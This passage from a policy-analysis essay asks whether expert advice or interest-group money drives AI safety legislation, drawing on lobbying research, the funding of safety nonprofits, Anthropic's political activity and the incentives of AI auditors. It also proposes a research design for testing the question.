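Money may still matter despite that result. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, which makes the effect of resources hard to see. Existing policy may also reflect what wealthy groups won years earlier. A study that starts with the issues lobbyists are working on will miss ideas that legislators dropped because they expected a fight.

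In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. They then estimated how adoption depended on the views of people with middle incomes, the views of people near the top tenth by income, and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

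With each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people with middle incomes. By these figures, average citizens had almost no independent influence, though they often got what they wanted because affluent people usually wanted it too.

This agreement between income groups is also the basis of the main criticisms. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that middle-income and affluent majorities disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent side got its way on 53 percent of those and the middle-income side on 47 percent, a split too even to suggest an oligarchy. Omar Bashir showed that the original model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens and explains little of the variation in outcomes.

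For AI safety, the choice of questions is a bigger problem. Pollsters ask about issues that people have heard of, so the 1,779 questions leave out most of the quiet, technical provisions on which Culpepper expects business to do best. The study also doesn't measure what experts thought. If affluent people read more about policy, some of the influence that Gilens and Page attribute to them might come from the experts they read.

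The economist Karam Kang tried to estimate the causal effect of lobbying in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). Companies spend most where they expect a close fight, so a simple comparison of spending and results will mislead. Kang therefore built a model of firms that choose how much to spend while expecting their opponents to do the same. She fitted it to federal energy legislation and energy lobbying in 2007 and 2008.

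Kang estimates that energy companies' lobbying spending had a real but very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet earned an average return of over 130 percent. Both can be true because the stakes are so large. If a bill would cost an AI developer $500 million, lowering its chance of passing by half a percentage point is worth $2.5 million. It would be sensible for the developer to spend $1 million on this, even though the spending would almost never change the result. Kang's estimate depends on the model being roughly right about how firms decide, and energy companies may have had better-established contacts in Congress than AI companies do.

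### A better test

None of this research compares expert support with industry opposition on the same set of AI safety proposals. A researcher could do so by recording both before anyone knows which proposals will pass.

The sample should start with expert papers, company policy statements and nonprofits' proposals as well as bills. Otherwise it will miss ideas that no legislator dared to introduce. Each provision should count separately, since New York's RAISE Act became law without its main demand. For each provision, coders who don't know the outcome would record:

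- how many relevant experts support it, from a survey that also asks who funds them
- whether each developer, trade association, union and nonprofit supports or opposes it
- its salience, from news coverage and polls in the months before groups take positions
- its yearly cost to developers beyond what they already spend

Some of these records exist. The state Senate's analysis of SB 1047 counted supporters and opponents, according to LexisNexis' *Fight Over AI Bill in CA, Skyrocketing Bitcoin ATM Fraud, More*. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, coded the submissions on the AI Action Plan while the White House was still writing it, so they couldn't adjust their categories to fit the final plan. In their tests, two language models agreed on a respondent's general outlook only about 85 percent of the time, which suggests that people should check at least a sample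 of the models' coding.

Salience is the easiest of the four to leave out, but doing so could give the wrong answer. In a hypothetical set of 200 proposals, the large developers oppose half.

| Proposals | Developers opposed | Developers did not oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Low salience | 0 of 20 passed (0%) | 16 of 80 passed (20%) |
| High salience | 24 of 80 passed (30%) | 8 of 20 passed (40%) |
| All | 24 of 100 passed (24%) | 24 of 100 passed (24%) |

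The bottom row suggests that opposition makes no difference. In fact it lowers the pass rate by 20 points on quiet proposals and 10 points on prominent ones. The totals hide this because developers mostly opposed prominent proposals, which pass more often. A simple equation reproduces the four pass rates:

P = 0.20 − 0.20·I + 0.20·S + 0.10·I·S

P is the proposal's chance of passing, I is 1 if developers oppose it and 0 if they don't, and S is 1 if salience is high and 0 if it is low. The last term is the amount by which high salience offsets the effect of developers' opposition.

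A real analysis would add expert support and cost to this equation. The demand-side theory predicts that expert support will make little difference once the analysis accounts for cost and every group's position, while the expertise view predicts that it will still matter. The conditional view predicts that the last term will be positive, as it is here.

The coders should measure a bill's salience before groups take positions on it. If developers' advertisements against a bill make it famous, its salience is partly a result of their opposition, and adjusting for salience would hide some of the opposition's effect. *GPS-Bench* (2026) also suggests that timing matters, because language models in its forecasting test predicted the passage of AI bills better when they knew about earlier events.

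To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 30 and 40 percent in the invented table, a researcher would need about 350 prominent proposals that developers opposed and about 350 that they didn't. The three state frontier laws are far too few. The more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the states each year would be enough if researchers included subjects such as hiring and deepfakes, but the answer would then be less specific to frontier safety.

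Even a large sample can't rule out a hidden cause that affects both expert support and passage, so researchers need experiments. A nonprofit that can brief only half of a state's legislators on an audit bill could choose that half at random, and researchers could then compare co-sponsorship and votes in the two halves. A bill that developers are fighting would be the better test, since the Brazilian experiment has already covered the easy case. Legislators follow better-informed colleagues, as the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* describes, so the advice would spread to offices that weren't briefed and the effect would look smaller than it was. Randomising whole states would reduce this problem but limit the sample to 50.

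## Whether safety researchers are themselves an interest group

Testing whether experts influence AI policy requires deciding how to classify groups like Encode, one of the three nonprofits behind California's SB 53. The law is evidence for the expertise view if Encode's staff count as experts, but it supports the demand-side theory if they count as an interest group, because an organised body with donors and lawyers sought the rule and got it. Classifying all safety researchers as an interest group would mean that no law could count as evidence for the expertise view.

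Haas's test is whether a group would change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The test is hard to apply to AI safety researchers because no evidence has yet settled how likely a catastrophe is. Critics have mostly looked at the researchers' funding instead.

### Fellowships and foundations

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation by Bordelon published in Politico in October 2023, reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. These fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI rules. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

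Deborah Raji, who had helped design a system for third-party audits, argued that Open Philanthropy was promoting licensing, which only a few large companies could afford. The New American, a conservative magazine, also reports the foundation's reply that it was separate from Horizon, the organisation that ran the fellowship. But Horizon received its first $2.9 million from the foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, so the two probably shared an outlook whether or not the foundation chose the fellows.

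Some people did plan to influence government this way. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes a 2017 speech by Jason Matheny, who later worked for President Biden and then ran the research organisation RAND. He urged followers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, to take government jobs, and said that even "fairly junior positions" could have great influence. A RAND spokesperson said Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

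Paid fellowships are common in Washington, though. TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, and its founder copied the idea from a fellowship for medical professionals, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). In the three years after Politico's article, Congress enacted none of the main safety proposals, including licensing, so "took over Washington" looks like an exaggeration.

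The funding has grown since then. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, reports in *Funders* that it received $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The AI Policy Institute, which polls voters about AI and briefs legislators, lists $1.6 million in grants from another philanthropic fund over 12 months and says it would have to cut back its polling without more donations.

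A foundation can change the advice legislators hear without changing any expert's mind. Suppose 20 of 100 AI experts favour strict rules and 80 don't. The foundation pays 15 of the 20 to work in Washington, and only 5 of the 80 go there without its funding. Three-quarters of the experts legislators meet will favour strict rules, although all of them are saying what they believe.

### Anthropic's money and its employees' money

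Many safety advocates are rich, partly because they joined the AI industry early, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. When Alex Bores announced his run for Congress in October 2025, he raised $1.2 million on the first day. Three-quarters of his donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy safety advocates, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported the following February. A new political committee was also running advertisements for him, and at the end of 2025 its only funder was an Anthropic employee. (The newsletter has a stake in this subject too, since it disclosed in October 2025 that Open Philanthropy was its main funder.)

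Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic said it gave because "vast resources" were already flowing to groups that oppose safety rules (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the company's behaviour a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

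Future donations could matter more than past ones. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (2026). The company's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If the founders together owned only 1 percent of it, their pledge would be worth $12 billion. Much of that may go to other causes, but a safety nonprofit that hopes for a share has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic.

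The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backed SB 1047, says in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are roughly its only funder, which discourages other groups from criticising the company. The funding claim is wrong, or at least badly overstated. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Epoch AI, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Support Us* that it takes no money from industry. It is more plausible that the prospect of future gifts discourages criticism.

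### Beliefs that came before the money

Some of the main supporters of audits wanted them long before any law could have made audits profitable. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and founded METR, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should test AI models, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Illinois enacted the first American audit mandate for frontier developers four years later. Miles Brundage called for third-party audits in 2020 and later co-founded a nonprofit that promotes them.

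This counts against the idea that donors bought these people's opinions. Donors may still have had influence, because a foundation can choose to support people who already agree with it, as in the example of the 100 experts.

In 2025 OpenAI sent sweeping subpoenas to several nonprofits, including Encode, to try to prove that its rival Elon Musk was behind its critics. It found no links to him, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. That rules out only one possible backer, but few such accusations are tested so thoroughly.

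### When advocates attack Anthropic

Some safety advocates have acted in ways that could hurt Anthropic, which is evidence against the view that they serve its interests. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he believes Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". The following month Yoshua Bengio published an essay urging employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. Financial interest is a poor explanation for taking his advice, since anyone who did would give up a very large salary.

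Companies can still turn such warnings to their advantage. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that both companies used the attention to present themselves as cautious leaders when they hoped to sell shares soon. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also distracts from existing harms, such as the military use of AI.

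On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). More than 1,000 people have signed, including some who want AI development to slow down and others who want it to speed up. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists among the signatories the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI.

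The statement shows that the safety movement doesn't simply take orders from Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about groups that depend on the company, because the Center for AI Safety may not be one of them. The Center itself argues that the dependent groups keep quiet.

The reaction to a draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices is more informative because it concerned policy. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The bill could also have overridden stronger state laws.

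Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who favours strict safety rules, argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock, a policy analyst whom he quotes, thought the draft bill fairly reasonable. Bullock considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns, but better on auditors' access to information. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then promised to revise the preemption clause so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

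Advocates criticised a bill from their supposed patron, and the patron made some concessions. A stricter test would be whether Public First Action would campaign against such a bill. The group takes money from Anthropic but says it opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*.

### What counts as an interest

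Whether safety groups count as interest groups depends mostly on how many of three motives the definition includes. A material interest is money that a person or organisation stands to gain or lose from a policy. A professional interest is a stake in jobs, budgets, status or demand for one's expertise. A moral commitment is a wish for some outcome, such as preventing a catastrophe, regardless of personal gain.

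| What counts as an interest | METR | Center for AI Safety | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material interests only | Barely | Barely | Yes |
| Professional interests too | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moral commitments too | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR could earn a lot from compulsory audits if it sold them, but it says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. However, it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates, and a small part of its income already comes from European regulation, through advising the European AI Office. Its professional interest is much stronger than its financial one, because METR would become more important and its staff more influential if governments relied on evaluations.

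The Center for AI Safety would not collect fees under any of the main proposals. But it needs donations and attention, and attacking a famous company just before a record share sale is a good way to get attention. Its moral views would lead it to make the same attack, so we can't tell from the statement which motive mattered more. In 2023 the centre said that individual donors did not determine its policies, but *AI leaders publish desultory public statement addressing 'risk of extinction'*, an article on Telecoms.com, complained that the centre had not named them.

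Anthropic is harder to judge than its place in the table suggests, because it has material interests but may sometimes act against them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer. Amodei listed decisions that had hurt the company in some way, including support for SB 53, strict filters on biology questions, a delayed model release, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin's list included the draft bill and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

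Some items on Amodei's list are better evidence than others. SB 53 mostly required things Anthropic already did, and chip export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Delaying a release and turning away customers both reduce revenue, so they are harder to explain by material interest. Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision.

The demand-side theory is testable only if moral commitments don't count as interests, so the test is how well a group's material and professional interests predict which proposals it supports. A nonprofit funded by donations may gain from alarming people, but it can do that while campaigning for audits, licences or a pause, so its need for donations explains little about which rule it chooses. An audit firm's financial interest predicts its position on audits much more precisely.

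### What evaluators want

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage co-founded in 2025, wants every frontier developer to undergo audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a goal of $13 million. The money would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI says it doesn't want to become a commercial auditor, though it plans some pilot audits with companies.

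AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving, some current and former employees of frontier developers, and Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verification organisations. The AI Underwriting Company, which also donates, has a commercial reason to support auditing because it insures AI systems and writes standards that auditors could check. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides most of the institute's money.

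AVERI also asks for things that auditors might dislike. Brundage suggests a body like the one that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, because he worries that auditors will otherwise produce many poor audits to make money. An audit firm that cared only about profit would want audits to be mandatory but would not want its own work inspected.

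Evaluators have formed an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls an industry group. AVERI is a founding member, and its staff helped write the forum's first standard. This is a normal way for a profession to start, but it gives evaluators an organisation that could later lobby for them.

Eastland describes how the Trump administration distrusted evaluators linked to effective altruism. This distrust began before any audit law had made those evaluators richer. In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, accused safety organisations of lacking intellectual diversity and humility about their biases. He was describing a shared outlook, which can distort research even when nobody profits.

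Safety evaluations also drew scientific criticism. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that many tests for deceptive behaviour relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Sacks cited the report as proof that the tests were designed to grab headlines. The institute runs such tests itself, so its criticism is better evidence of a problem than Sacks's. Evaluators who seem partisan or careless will lose some of the recognition that, in Haas's account, gives experts their influence.

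### How an audit law creates its own supporters

Illinois developers will have to hire auditors every year from 2028, and some auditing firms will come to depend on the law for income. Political scientists call this policy feedback. A policy changes which groups exist and what they want, and those groups then influence later policy.

Under the hypothetical audit rule, five developers pay $20 million a year each. If auditors receive all of it and keep a tenth as profit, they make $10 million a year from the rule. If the rule would otherwise be repealed, they could reasonably spend up to that much every year to keep it, which is more than AVERI planned to spend on all its work. The developers would still have more at stake, but their opponents would now include the auditors as well as a scattered public and a few nonprofits. In Wilson's terms, entrepreneurial politics would have become interest-group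 politics.

The firms that benefit from the mandate may not be the ones that argued for it. METR's policy bars it from taking developers' fees, and *We are committed to transparency* limits FAR.AI's income from AI developers to 10 percent of its revenue. Brundage expects accounting and testing companies to enter the market. Those companies, which would have no particular reason to worry about AI catastrophes, would still have a good reason to defend the mandate.

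Auditors may also try to extend the law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 business owners to found an inspection association. It grew into the TÜV system, which now also certifies cars and medical devices. Much of that growth was probably useful, since unsafe cars can also kill people.

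Feedback doesn't explain every demand for wider audits. By April 2026, Brundage was already arguing that audits should examine whole companies instead of individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*). At that time, no American auditor was earning money from a mandate to audit frontier AI.

More auditing doesn't necessarily mean more safety, because the client can switch auditors. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. The Illinois ban on financial ties doesn't remove this problem, since an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

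Auditors' lobbying after 2028 should give some evidence of their motives. A firm that mainly wants fees would ask Illinois to extend its law to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and would oppose creating an inspector with the power to fine auditors. A firm that supported the inspector, or told legislators that government testers should replace private auditors for the most dangerous models, would be arguing against its own financial interest.
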